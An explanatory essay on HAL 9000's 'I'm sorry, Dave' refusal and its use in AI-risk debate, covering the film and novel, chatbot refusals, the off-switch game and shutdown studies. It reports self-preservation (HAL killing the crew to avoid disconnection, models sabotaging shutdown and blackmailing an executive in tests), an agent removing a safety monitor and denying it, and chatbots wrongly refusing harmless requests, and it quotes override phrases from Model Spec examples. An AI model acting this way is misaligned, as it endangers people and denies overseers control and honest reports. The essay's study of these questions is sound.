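# HAL 9000's "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that" in the debate about AI risk

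## What happens at the pod bay doors, and why does HAL refuse?

HAL 9000 is the talking computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in the 1968 science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stanley Kubrick directed the film and wrote it with the British novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke's novel of the same title came out a few months after the film, and his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, followed in 1982. About a hundred minutes into the film, the astronaut Dave Bowman is outside the ship in a one-man pod and asks HAL to open the pod bay doors. HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

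Writers often quote the line in arguments about artificial intelligence, whether a chatbot has refused a request, an AI system has disobeyed in a test, or somebody has proposed that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off. Because HAL is fictional, he can illustrate these arguments but cannot settle them. What he illustrates depends a good deal on why he refuses, and Kubrick and Clarke gave different explanations.

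### The scene in the film

Discovery carries five men toward Jupiter. Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and the other three are hibernating until the ship arrives. HAL runs the ship, keeps the sleepers alive, plays chess with Poole and admires Bowman's sketches. Early in the voyage he tells a television interviewer that computers of his series are "foolproof and incapable of error". *All HAL 9000 Phrases from the Movie* (Wobisch, 2017) gives this wording and includes running times, so readers can check the order of events.

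The trouble starts during a conversation about the mission's secrecy. HAL asks Bowman whether he has second thoughts about the mission, and mentions the tight security, the rumors of something dug up on the Moon and the separate training of the three hibernating astronauts. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a psychological report on the crew. HAL says he is, apologizes, and ten seconds later announces a fault in the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth. He predicts that the unit will fail completely within 72 hours.

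The astronauts retrieve the unit and find nothing wrong with it. HAL recommends putting it back and letting it fail so they can trace the cause. Mission Control concludes that HAL has made a mistake, but HAL replies that the discrepancy "can only be attributable to human error". Bowman and Poole then shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them. They agree that if the unit keeps working, they will have to disconnect him, which means shutting down his higher functions while the ship's automatic systems keep running. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window. As Gizmodo's *Lip reading in 2001* points out, the scene comes right before the intermission, so cinema audiences knew during the break that HAL had discovered the plan, while the astronauts did not.

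Poole goes outside to put the unit back, and HAL uses a pod to kill him. When Bowman asks what happened, HAL says, "I'm sorry Dave, I don't have enough information." Bowman takes another pod to fetch the body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL cuts off life support to the three sleepers. A synopsis titled *2001* on a Washington State University site also places the sleepers' deaths before the refusal at the doors. By the time HAL says his famous line, he has killed four people. The line is the first time he openly refuses an order, and it comes at the end of his revolt.

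Wobisch puts the exchange at ninety-six seconds, from HAL's "Affirmative, Dave. I read you" to his "Goodbye". When Bowman asks what the problem is, HAL says that Bowman knows as well as he does, then adds, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." He says he knows of the plan to disconnect him and cannot allow it, and explains that he found out by lip-reading. Bowman says he will use the emergency airlock, and HAL replies that he will find that rather difficult without a helmet.

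HAL says "can't" to be polite. He controls the doors and could open them, and within half a minute he is talking about what he will allow rather than what he is able to do. Kubrick deliberately made HAL sound mild. He told Joseph Gelmis, in an interview for *The Film Director as Superstar*, that he replaced Martin Balsam, the first actor to record the voice, because Balsam sounded too colloquially American, and chose the Canadian Douglas Rain for his "bland mid-Atlantic accent".

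Bowman forces his way in through the emergency airlock. He opens it from outside with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's hatch with its explosive bolts, crosses the gap without a helmet and floods the airlock with air. He then climbs into the chamber that holds HAL's memory and removes the modules one at a time. HAL talks to him for about five minutes, admitting to "some very poor decisions recently", promising that his work will return to normal, asking Bowman to stop and saying several times that he is afraid. Finally, HAL recites the date he became operational and sings "Daisy", a song from his first training, more and more slowly. A recorded briefing then starts to play. Bowman learns from it that the mission's real purpose is to follow up evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth, and that HAL alone on board has known this all along.

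### The novel has no such scene

In *2001* (Clarke, 1968), Bowman is never outside the doors. The ship is bound for Saturn, and the decision to shut HAL down comes from Earth. In chapter 23, Mission Control warns the crew that it may have to disconnect the computer temporarily for analysis and run the ship by radio. HAL then predicts a second antenna failure. In chapter 24, the chief programmer, Dr. Simonson, appears on the screen, says that the trouble looks like "a programming conflict" and orders the disconnection. He is partway through the instructions when the antenna swings off target and the picture cuts out. HAL announces that the unit has failed, as he predicted.

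Poole goes out to replace it in chapter 25, and a pod under HAL's control hits and kills him. Bowman cannot believe it was murder, but he does not want to be alone, so in chapter 26 he asks for manual control of the hibernation units to wake all three sleepers himself. HAL objects that only one replacement is needed, offers to handle the revival, and suggests a stress pill. When Bowman orders HAL to comply, HAL gives the book's closest equivalent to the film's line: "I'm sorry, Dave, but in accordance with special subroutine C1435-dash-4". Under that subroutine, the computer takes command when the crew are "dead or incapacitated", and HAL has decided that Bowman is too upset to command intelligently.

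Bowman threatens HAL with complete disconnection. HAL gives way at once ("You're certainly the boss") and switches the hibernation units to manual control. Bowman is starting to revive the first man when he hears the distant motor of the airlock doors. HAL has opened the ship to space. The sleepers die, but Bowman reaches an emergency shelter with oxygen and a spacesuit. In chapter 28 he goes to the computer's vault and takes HAL's mind apart block by block, because he cannot "pull the plug" on the machine that keeps the ship working.

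Two of these changes matter for anyone who quotes the story. In the film, two men privately plan to disconnect HAL, whereas in the novel the people responsible for him formally order it. The film's HAL, the one people quote, also tells Bowman directly that he will not obey. The novel's HAL is more deceptive. He refuses openly at first, but when that provokes a threat, he pretends to comply while he prepares to kill everyone aboard.

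The novel and the film are separate versions of the story, so the novel can't settle what the film means. Kubrick told Gelmis that he and Clarke began with a prose treatment of about 130 pages, and that the story changed in the screenplay and again during shooting. In one early draft, the computer refuses to kill. Clarke wrote the novel from all this material and some of the unedited footage, before he had seen the finished film. Each man was therefore free to decide HAL's motives for himself.

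### Four accounts of the motive

HAL gives two reasons in the film: he thinks Bowman will endanger the mission, and he does not want to be switched off. He does not say how they are related. He may want to stay on only because he believes the mission will fail without him, or he may be using the mission to hide his fear. His last speeches support both readings, since he professes "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission" and within a minute tells Bowman that he is afraid. He is also an unreliable witness. Eight minutes before the scene at the doors, he claimed to know too little to say what had happened to Poole.

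Kubrick traced HAL's behaviour to his mistake about the antenna. He told Gelmis that HAL had an acute emotional crisis because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility", and called it a nervous breakdown. He thought this plausible for a real machine too, because by his account most advanced computer theorists expected any computer that was more intelligent than man and able to learn from experience to develop fear, love, hate and envy. The explanation fits the film closely. HAL boasts of a perfect record, blames human error when Earth contradicts him, and turns violent once he learns that his colleagues mean to act on the mistake. On this reading, HAL keeps the doors shut because Dave could otherwise reach the memory chamber and disconnect him, which would confirm that he was wrong. Kubrick did not mention the secret orders in his answer.

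The philosopher Daniel Dennett was unconvinced by the premise of a computer that cannot err. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) reprints his 1990s essay on HAL, from David Stork's collection *HAL's Legacy*, with a new introduction by Stork. HAL's name is short for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a shortcut that a program uses when there are too many possibilities to check, saving time at the risk of being wrong. A machine that works this way and is also infallible comes close to a contradiction, and Dennett calls this the weakest point in Clarke's narrative. The objection weakens Kubrick's explanation less than it seems to, because Kubrick described a machine that wrongly believes itself infallible, which is a coherent character.

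Clarke gives his own explanation in chapter 27 of the novel, told from inside HAL's mind. HAL exists to carry out his program, and concealing the truth feels wrong to him. But the mission's planners have ordered him to hide its purpose from Bowman and Poole, who would be giving television interviews in the first weeks of the flight and might let something slip. The strain makes HAL commit errors that he would deny. He comes to feel the radio link with Earth, over which others monitor his performance, as the voice of a conscience he can no longer fully obey, and he tries to break the link without admitting it to himself. Clarke writes that this was "still a relatively minor problem", which HAL might have managed as most people manage their neuroses, until he was threatened with disconnection. HAL has never slept and does not know that a sleeper can wake, so he thinks disconnection means death.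 He decides to protect himself and then continue the mission alone, as his emergency orders provide.

The fourth account comes from Clarke's sequel, *2010*, in which a new expedition reaches the abandoned ship and HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, repairs him. At the end of chapter 26, the official Heywood Floyd reports the findings to Washington. Floyd writes that the cause was a conflict between HAL's basic purpose, to process information "without distortion or concealment", and the demands of security. HAL fell into what Chandra calls a Hofstadter-Moebius loop (Clarke's invention) and became paranoid toward the people monitoring him from Earth. To cut the link with them, he reported a fault that did not exist. This direct lie made his condition worse and led to a confrontation with the crew. An essay on a University of Southern California site, also titled *2001*, quotes the shorter diagnosis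 that Chandra gives in the 1984 film of the sequel: "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie."

### Did HAL kill so that he could stop lying?

The texts only partly support the explanation in many retellings that HAL kills the crew to reconcile two orders. He must report truthfully and he must keep the secret, and he can do both if the crew are dead because there is nobody left to deceive. This explanation is attractive because it makes HAL seem literal-minded rather than murderous.

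Chapter 27 of Clarke's novel gives the least support to the popular version, in which HAL kills because he has to lie. In the chapter, keeping the secret causes HAL's errors, and the threat of disconnection causes the killing. Clarke writes that HAL could have lived with the first problem had he not faced the second, and the study guide LitCharts summarizes the chapter the same way. HAL's decision to "remove the source of his frustrations" does lend the popular version some support, since those frustrations include having to lie. But in the sentence just before that phrase, Clarke writes that HAL will protect himself, and the preceding paragraph is about death.

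The killings in the novel also fit the summary poorly. According to chapter 27, the three sleepers had trained for the real mission and already knew the secret, so HAL had no need to lie to them. He killed them anyway, as Bowman was waking them to help against him. The lying was also due to end soon. Clarke has HAL brooding over the approaching day when his colleagues must learn that he had helped to deceive them, which sounds more like dread of exposure than the burden of a permanent contradiction.

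The film is less clear on the first point, because its recorded briefing implies that nobody on board except HAL knew. It does contain the elements of the secrecy explanation, in that briefing and in the conversation HAL breaks off to report the fault, where he discusses rumors he knows to be true. Kubrick left viewers to make the connection, and HAL does not mention the secret at the doors.

Most of the summary does seem to come from the sequel, where Floyd's report runs from the contradictory orders to the killings and never names the threat of disconnection as the trigger. But the claim that HAL killed in order to stop lying is still an inference. Floyd suggests that HAL came to see killing his colleagues as "the only way out of the situation", which by then included a false fault report and a quarrel with the crew as well as the original secret. He says in the same sentence that this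 part is a guess. He is also a self-confessed layman passing on what an exhausted and defensive Chandra has told him. And he has a stake in the matter, because the inquiries into the lost mission ended his career in Washington, and he reminds his readers that he objected to the secrecy at the time. A better summary of the 1968 novel is that HAL became unreliable because of the secrecy, and dangerous because he feared disconnection.

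### Could HAL plead self-defense?

If HAL acts out of fear of disconnection, he may have something like a legal defense, which Dennett tries to build. He starts from *mens rea*, the guilty mind that the law requires for murder. It requires purposes and beliefs of the right kind but no emotion, and Dennett grants a simple version of these even to a chess computer. Moral responsibility also requires the ability to have beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. HAL shows this ability when he notices that he is puzzled, or complains that he cannot put a suspicion out of his mind. He is therefore the sort of being that could be guilty, so Dennett considers the excuses of insanity, brainwashing and duress. Duress applies when a rational agent does harm for an overwhelmingly good reason, and killing in self-defense is the clearest case.

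Bowman was not trying to kill HAL, which weakens HAL's defense. Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL was assault, because it put him into an indefinite coma against his will, but that Bowman only moved the memory blocks out of HAL's reach and did not smash them. The sequel supports this, since Chandra puts the missing modules back and HAL works again. A person who kills to avoid being put to sleep has a weak defense. HAL's is stronger if he could not understand the difference between sleep and death, and Dennett would partly blame trainers who failed to tell him that a reversible coma exists. HAL had never slept, according to chapter 27, which supports Dennett's point. But in chapter 23, HAL heard a message in which Mission Control used the word "temporarily", which makes it harder to argue that he did not understand.

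The plea is also much weaker for HAL's killing of the three unconscious men, who had threatened nobody, than for his actions against Bowman and Poole, who in the film were planning to disconnect him. If the sequel's account is correct and HAL invented the fault, he brought the threat on himself.

Dennett's last argument returns to the first reason HAL gives at the doors. If HAL sincerely believed that the mission would fail without him and that it mattered more than any life aboard, he would face the same dilemma as a human officer with that belief. Dennett asks readers what they would do in that position. Dennett concedes that HAL's grounds for the belief are unclear. In the novel they look weak, because when Mission Control first raised disconnection, it also told the crew that it had studied running the ship from Earth and found this perfectly satisfactory.

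## What do headlines mean when they quote HAL about a chatbot?

In 2005 the American Film Institute asked 1,500 film artists, critics and historians to pick the hundred greatest quotations from American films. One criterion was that viewers use the words in their own lives. Number 78 was Bowman's request to HAL in *2001*, rather than the reply that writers on AI usually quote. *100 Greatest American Movie Quotes*, a copy of the list on a personal site, gives the line as "Open the pod bay doors, please, HAL."

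The reply is easier to reuse because it doesn't mention the ship or the doors. "That" can refer to anything a machine has just declined to do, and any name can replace Dave's. HAL also has a habit of apologizing. Wobisch's list of his phrases includes "I'm sorry Frank, I think you missed it", which he says to Poole during their chess game, long before anything has gone wrong. By the time HAL refuses to open the doors, the audience already associates the phrase with good manners.

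### Six pieces and four kinds of behavior

A writer who quotes the line about a real system may mean that a voice assistant recited a joke its makers wrote for it, that a chatbot declined a request because of its developer's rules or because it couldn't do what the user wanted, or that a system disobeyed an instruction in a test. Only the test case involves a machine going against the people in charge of it, as HAL does.

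Apple's Siri has stock joke replies for people who ask it to open the pod bay doors. These replies aren't refusals, because there are no doors to open and the user was hoping for the joke.

Six pieces that refer to HAL illustrate the remaining uses. One is undated and the others are from 2025 and 2026. Two are opinion columns, one comes from a campaign group and one from a personal newsletter, so this sample can show how widely the uses vary but not which is most common.

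Two of the six are about refusals. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (*New Media & Society*), Zappavigna (2025) examined how chatbots word their replies to requests they treat as unsafe. The replies open with an apology, then tend to raise the stakes between chatbot and user by bringing in questions of right and wrong, much as HAL apologizes and then cites the importance of the mission. In *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, the newsletter writer jacknikodem complains that Google's chatbot Gemini declines many requests as "unsafe" when the knowledge is not hard to extract anyway. The writer thinks lack of knowledge or confidence would be a better reason to decline, but warns against taking the analogy too far, because HAL did horrible things.

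Two others are about machines that resist being turned off. On June 3, 2025, the campaign site MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted the line in full to describe tests by the research group Palisade. By its account, three OpenAI models had "sabotaged" a request to shut down, one of them in as many as 12 of 100 trials. The quotation fits these tests badly, because HAL announces his refusal and a program can sabotage its own shutdown without announcing anything. The novel's HAL, who gives way to Bowman and then quietly opens the airlock, would be a closer match. *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece of November 22, argues that although Bowman did manage to shut HAL down, people may find today's advanced models harder to stop.

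In the last two pieces, HAL represents machines that turn on people in general, and neither piece describes a particular chatbot refusing a request. In *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026*, published on the technology site BGR on July 5, Greenbaum (2026) wrote that people in the 1960s imagined an AI turning against humanity like HAL, but that this can't happen yet. Naidoo (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *Hurtling into the unknown as science fiction becomes fact*, a column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick* on October 16 that lists HAL among its keywords. Naidoo argued that warnings about AI competing with humans for resources have come too late.

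None of the six is mainly about a machine that was unable to do what it was asked, perhaps because such a machine makes a less interesting villain. HAL's name is used for an over-cautious chatbot, a model that interferes with its own shutdown and a general fear about the future, so a reader who sees it in a headline still has to find out what the system did.

### How a chatbot comes to decline a request

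Refusals come mostly from training. After a language model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it on sample conversations with good answers, some of which decline the request. People or other models then compare pairs of possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones. If the raters favor a refusal whenever somebody asks how to rob a bank, the model will tend to decline similar requests. It does not check requests against a list of forbidden questions, so there is no sharp line between what it refuses and what it answers.

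Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a long document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI released an earlier version, it said it intended the document to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. A business that builds a product on one of these models can add its own instructions, for example to discuss only recipes.

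A filter, or safety classifier, is a program separate from the main model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It can block an exchange regardless of what the main model would have done. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, published in The Register on June 10, Claburn (2026) reported that customers of Anthropic's newly released model Claude Fable 5 were running into refusals of harmless questions, and blamed "hyper-vigilant" classifiers. The headline seems to play on *Jerry Maguire*, so editors do not always quote HAL in stories about refusals.

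When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, it gave a good example of a harmless request, in which the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. The system receives the question along with any instructions from OpenAI and from the business that runs the app, which the shopkeeper usually cannot see. If a filter screens the question first and is triggered by "shoplifting methods" without accounting for "look out for", the exchange may end there. If the question gets through, the model generates a reply shaped by its training, which may well have included would-be thieves asking for the same information in nearly the same words, and raters who rightly preferred a refusal. If that resemblance outweighs the shopkeeper's stated purpose, the model will most likely refuse, and the shopkeeper reads "I can't help with that."

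OpenAI marked that reply as non-ideal and preferred a list of common methods. It acknowledged that someone could use advice on deterring shoplifters to shoplift, but classed this as misuse by a human and left it to the company's usage policies. OpenAI thus accepted a small risk of helping a thief so that honest shopkeepers could get an answer. A model that declines both requests avoids that risk but doesn't help the shopkeepers.

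Users still run into refusals of this kind. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a blog that collects complaints about AI, describes an update to Google's Gemini app in late August. On Google's support forums, users reported that the app now blocked harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a "security risk". They thought the filter was reacting to isolated words. In reviews after the update, the app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. According to a report posted on Google's developer forum before the update, the filters were also letting through explicit images they were supposed to stop. If so, Google could not fix the problem just by making the filters looser or stricter. The blog is hostile to its subject and relies on users' reports, which show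 that wrong refusals happen and annoy people, but not how often they happen.

Forum posts cannot show how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests, because people whose questions were answered have no reason to post. Measuring that requires giving the model a set of harmless requests and counting how many it declines. OpenAI has measured more broadly how consistently its models follow the Model Spec. GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5.4 Thinking's remaining 13% is not a rate of wrong refusals, because the tests also cover personality and tone, and a model can fail them by helping when it should have declined.

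### Can't or won't?

HAL can open the doors but refuses to. A chatbot's "can't" is harder to interpret. Sometimes it is literally true, as when a user asks it to fix some code but forgets to include the code. In the shopkeeper's case it is false, like HAL's, because the model could have written the list.

"Can't" can also mean "not allowed to." The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a reply very close to HAL's words as an example of a correct answer. A car dealer's chatbot has authority to offer deals from a catalog, and a customer orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't do that." The chatbot is able to write such an offer, and the Spec shows one as the wrong answer, but the chatbot doesn't have permission to make it. A shop assistant who says they "can't" give a refund after thirty days is using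 the word in the same way.

Customers know about shop rules, but chatbot users often do not know what instructions a chatbot has received. In another example from the 2025 edition, a user asks a recipe app's chatbot for the latest sports news, and it replies that its area of expertise is culinary. It declines because the developer wants it to stick to food, but the reply sounds like it lacks the knowledge. The same edition does require a model to be explicit when it cannot fulfill an instruction, with exceptions for confidential information. HAL is more forthcoming about his reason than many chatbots, though Bowman has to ask twice before he gives it.

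### Whose orders is the machine following?

When a chatbot declines a request, it is usually following someone's instructions. The 2025 Spec ranks instructions by their source, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one applies. What OpenAI calls root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. Next come OpenAI's other instructions, then those of the developer (here, the business that builds on the model), then the user's. Below these are defaults that anyone can change by implication. Text that the model finds on a web page has no authority.

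In most of the Spec's examples, the model refuses the user. For instance, a developer sets up a math tutor to give hints but never full solutions. If a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints. The model can also override the developer. In another example, a developer authorizes a library assistant to print any book in full. When a user asks for a book, the assistant should still decline, because OpenAI's rules on authors' rights outrank the developer's instructions.

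Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a real case with a much more serious request. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it declined. That user could fairly have quoted HAL, but from OpenAI's point of view the model was working as intended.

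Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a refusal still puts authority ahead of the user, but the authority may have no good claim to obedience.

HAL's position at the doors is different. Nobody has ordered him to leave Bowman outside, and Mission Control has already concluded that he made a mistake about the antenna. He appeals to the mission, but he has decided for himself that it requires this. The scene in the novel is a better match for a chatbot's refusal. There HAL cites a rule that his makers gave him, the seldom-quoted special subroutine C1435-dash-4, and applies it to a man who is neither dead nor incapacitated. This is close to a wrong refusal in the ordinary sense, where a system applies a real rule to a case it doesn't fit.

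OpenAI revised its rules on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organized the new edition around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, honesty, support for people's own choices, and care. As Constantin (2026) put it in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, a model should understand what people want rather than follow their instructions word for word.

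The ranking of OpenAI, developers and users has hardly changed, so this probably doesn't give users a better chance of prevailing over developers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally the same. The chatbot should presumably still refuse the customer who wants a car for a dollar.

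The new edition has more on models that put their own judgment above that of the person giving the orders. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences a user may have overlooked, such as later regret over an angry email. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Clarke's HAL does roughly the opposite when he judges Bowman too upset to command and takes over.

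The 2025 edition already barred models from making self-preservation or shutdown evasion a goal. Mowshowitz reports that a new section also requires models to support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down, and to say when they disagree with those people's decisions. Under these rules, HAL could have told Bowman that disconnection was a mistake, but he would still have had to open the doors.

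OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The week before, as Constantin noted, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, much as HAL claims not to know what happened to Poole. Less than four months earlier, Greenbaum had assured readers that nothing like HAL could happen yet.

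## Does HAL answer the claim that we could just switch it off?

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." This is a blunt version of the switch-off objection, which holds that a dangerous AI is no great threat because people can turn it off.

People control the electricity and hardware that computers need. A more careful version of the objection adds that a computer seems to have no reason to mind being switched off. Animals fear death because those that lacked the fear left fewer descendants, and nobody has bred software that way. Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals, since designers choose which systems "reproduce" and favor friendly, obedient ones. He is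 answering Dan Hendrycks, who thinks that competition between AI developers already exposes their systems to something like natural selection. If Boudry is right, HAL's fear in the memory chamber is one of the least realistic things about him.

People who reject the claim that we could just switch an AI off often cite HAL, and the Common Dreams article even treats him as the easy case. But HAL resists because Kubrick and Clarke wrote him that way, so a skeptic need not concede anything. The reply needs an argument that would work even if the film had never been made.

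### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system will usually do worse at its goal, whatever the goal is, if somebody stops it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead. If the robot compares the ways its errand might go, it will find that no coffee arrives when someone switches it off, so anything that makes this less likely helps it succeed, including avoiding the person with the switch. This is called instrumental self-preservation because the robot protects itself as a means to its goal, and needs no fear of death or survival instinct to do so.

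Training can produce the same tendency. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that a system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). It may also learn to seek them, and only some learning methods are free of both problems.

Boudry's point about domestication doesn't refute this argument, because a tame robot would still have a task to finish. But designers who select for obedience may also get a robot that stops when told. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly objects that a system can have many goals at once, and one of them may be respect for what people want. Staying switched on can help with the coffee and still be the wrong choice overall. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. He adds that anyone worried about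 human extinction has to show that systems would resist shutdown in situations where carrying on leads to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would ruin many goals too.

Omohundro's argument identifies a reason for an AI system to resist being switched off, but the system's other goals may outweigh it. Researchers can calculate how much a system should value a human's decision to stop it.

### The off-switch game

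In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the problem to one robot and one human. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot wants only what is good for the human but is unsure what that is.

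Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a human who errs with probability *e* | 10 × (1 − *e*) | −10 × *e* | 6 − 10*e* |

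Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth three times as much as acting, because the human blocks the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The benefit comes from the information in the human's choice, so a switch that lightning might trip at random would offer none.

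Humans make mistakes, though. If the human errs with probability *e*, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10*e* and acting is worth 2. Waiting is therefore better only if the human errs less than 40% of the time, which is also the chance that the plan is bad. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, as here, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good should wait if the human is less likely to err than the plan is to be bad. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely sure of +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10*e* by waiting, so it expects to do worse by waiting unless the human is perfect, in which case the two are equal.

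Overriding a human is sometimes the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. HAL treats Bowman like the toddler. He is already convinced that he cannot err, and in chapter 26 of the novel he describes himself to Bowman as "so much more capable" of supervising the ship. He is so confident in himself and has such a low opinion of the crew that he would keep the doors shut even if he wanted only what was best for the people who sent him. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* similarly describes him as a machine that followed the logic of its mission until it killed the crew. The off-switch game leaves out HAL's fear, so it explains only the first of the two reasons he gives at the doors.

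The obvious remedy is to build machines that doubt themselves, but doubt alone is not enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Yet the robot in the table is quite uncertain, and it would still do better to ignore a human who errs half the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a trade-off, in which a robot with too many doubts defers so often that it is hardly useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

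They also acknowledge a gap in their model, which treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot that could find out some other way might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes the robot already wants what is good for people, which is a large part of what engineers are trying to achieve.

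### Bowman wins

The film's ending makes it an awkward reply to the switch-off objection. HAL resists and kills four people, but one man without a helmet still gets in and disconnects him. Trump could reasonably cite the scene in support of his view. Bowman succeeds because the emergency airlock opens by hand from outside, and because everything that makes HAL intelligent is in one room that a person can enter, where HAL can only talk to him.

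The novel makes disconnection harder. In chapter 28, Clarke gives HAL six separately wired power systems and an armored nuclear back-up, so Bowman cannot cut the power. Doing so would also be disastrous, because without HAL the ship would be "a mechanical corpse". He has to remove only the higher functions, knowing that a "spasm reflex" could kill him within seconds. He can do it because his trainers had discussed the procedure with him, although none of them expected him to need it. Afterward, people on Earth take over many of HAL's duties by radio, despite the delay.

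The story thus combines three separate questions: whether a system would resist being switched off, whether it could succeed, and whether people could manage without it. In the novel, HAL resists and nearly succeeds, as Bowman reaches the emergency shelter only seconds before he would lose consciousness. Bowman can manage without HAL because the designers kept the ship's basic functions separate from HAL's mind. The answer to each question may be different for real systems. A hospital might find it very hard to turn off a program it relied on, even if the program was completely docile. A program that resisted could be easy to stop if someone else held its passwords.

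### Would a real system resist?

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials that the research group Palisade ran on thirteen language models. Some of the models hindered their own shutdown in these artificial tests, though the rates differed widely.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. The shutdown would have interrupted a task the models had been given. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning during a similar test and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main job. When they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown came before everything else, it stopped resisting. The same wording worked on two OpenAI models. It still worked when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced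 by a newer one, when a fear of death like HAL's should have been most visible.

When Palisade clarified its instructions, the results were more mixed. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 at first resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad concludes that the problem was largely confined to one model out of thirteen, and that a single study of a harmless task provides little evidence about catastrophes. Palisade was also surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it came in the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the application) than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt usually takes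 priority.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Palisade's title attributes the behavior to incomplete tasks, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute it to unclear priorities. Neither explanation involves a wish to live, but neither does Omohundro's argument. A model that obstructs its shutdown to finish some math problems is behaving like the coffee robot, so it is only weakly reassuring that the model was trying to do its job. It is more reassuring that a clear sentence fixed the problem in most of the models. It is harder to say whether such sentences will keep working, because a developer has to anticipate each conflict to write one, and more capable systems will have longer tasks in which conflicts can arise.

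The results most similar to HAL's behavior come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave models control of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. According to Perez, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Another version put the executive in mortal danger in a server room, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. This is similar to HAL leaving Bowman outside, but the researchers called the scenario "extremely contrived", and all of these models are now old.

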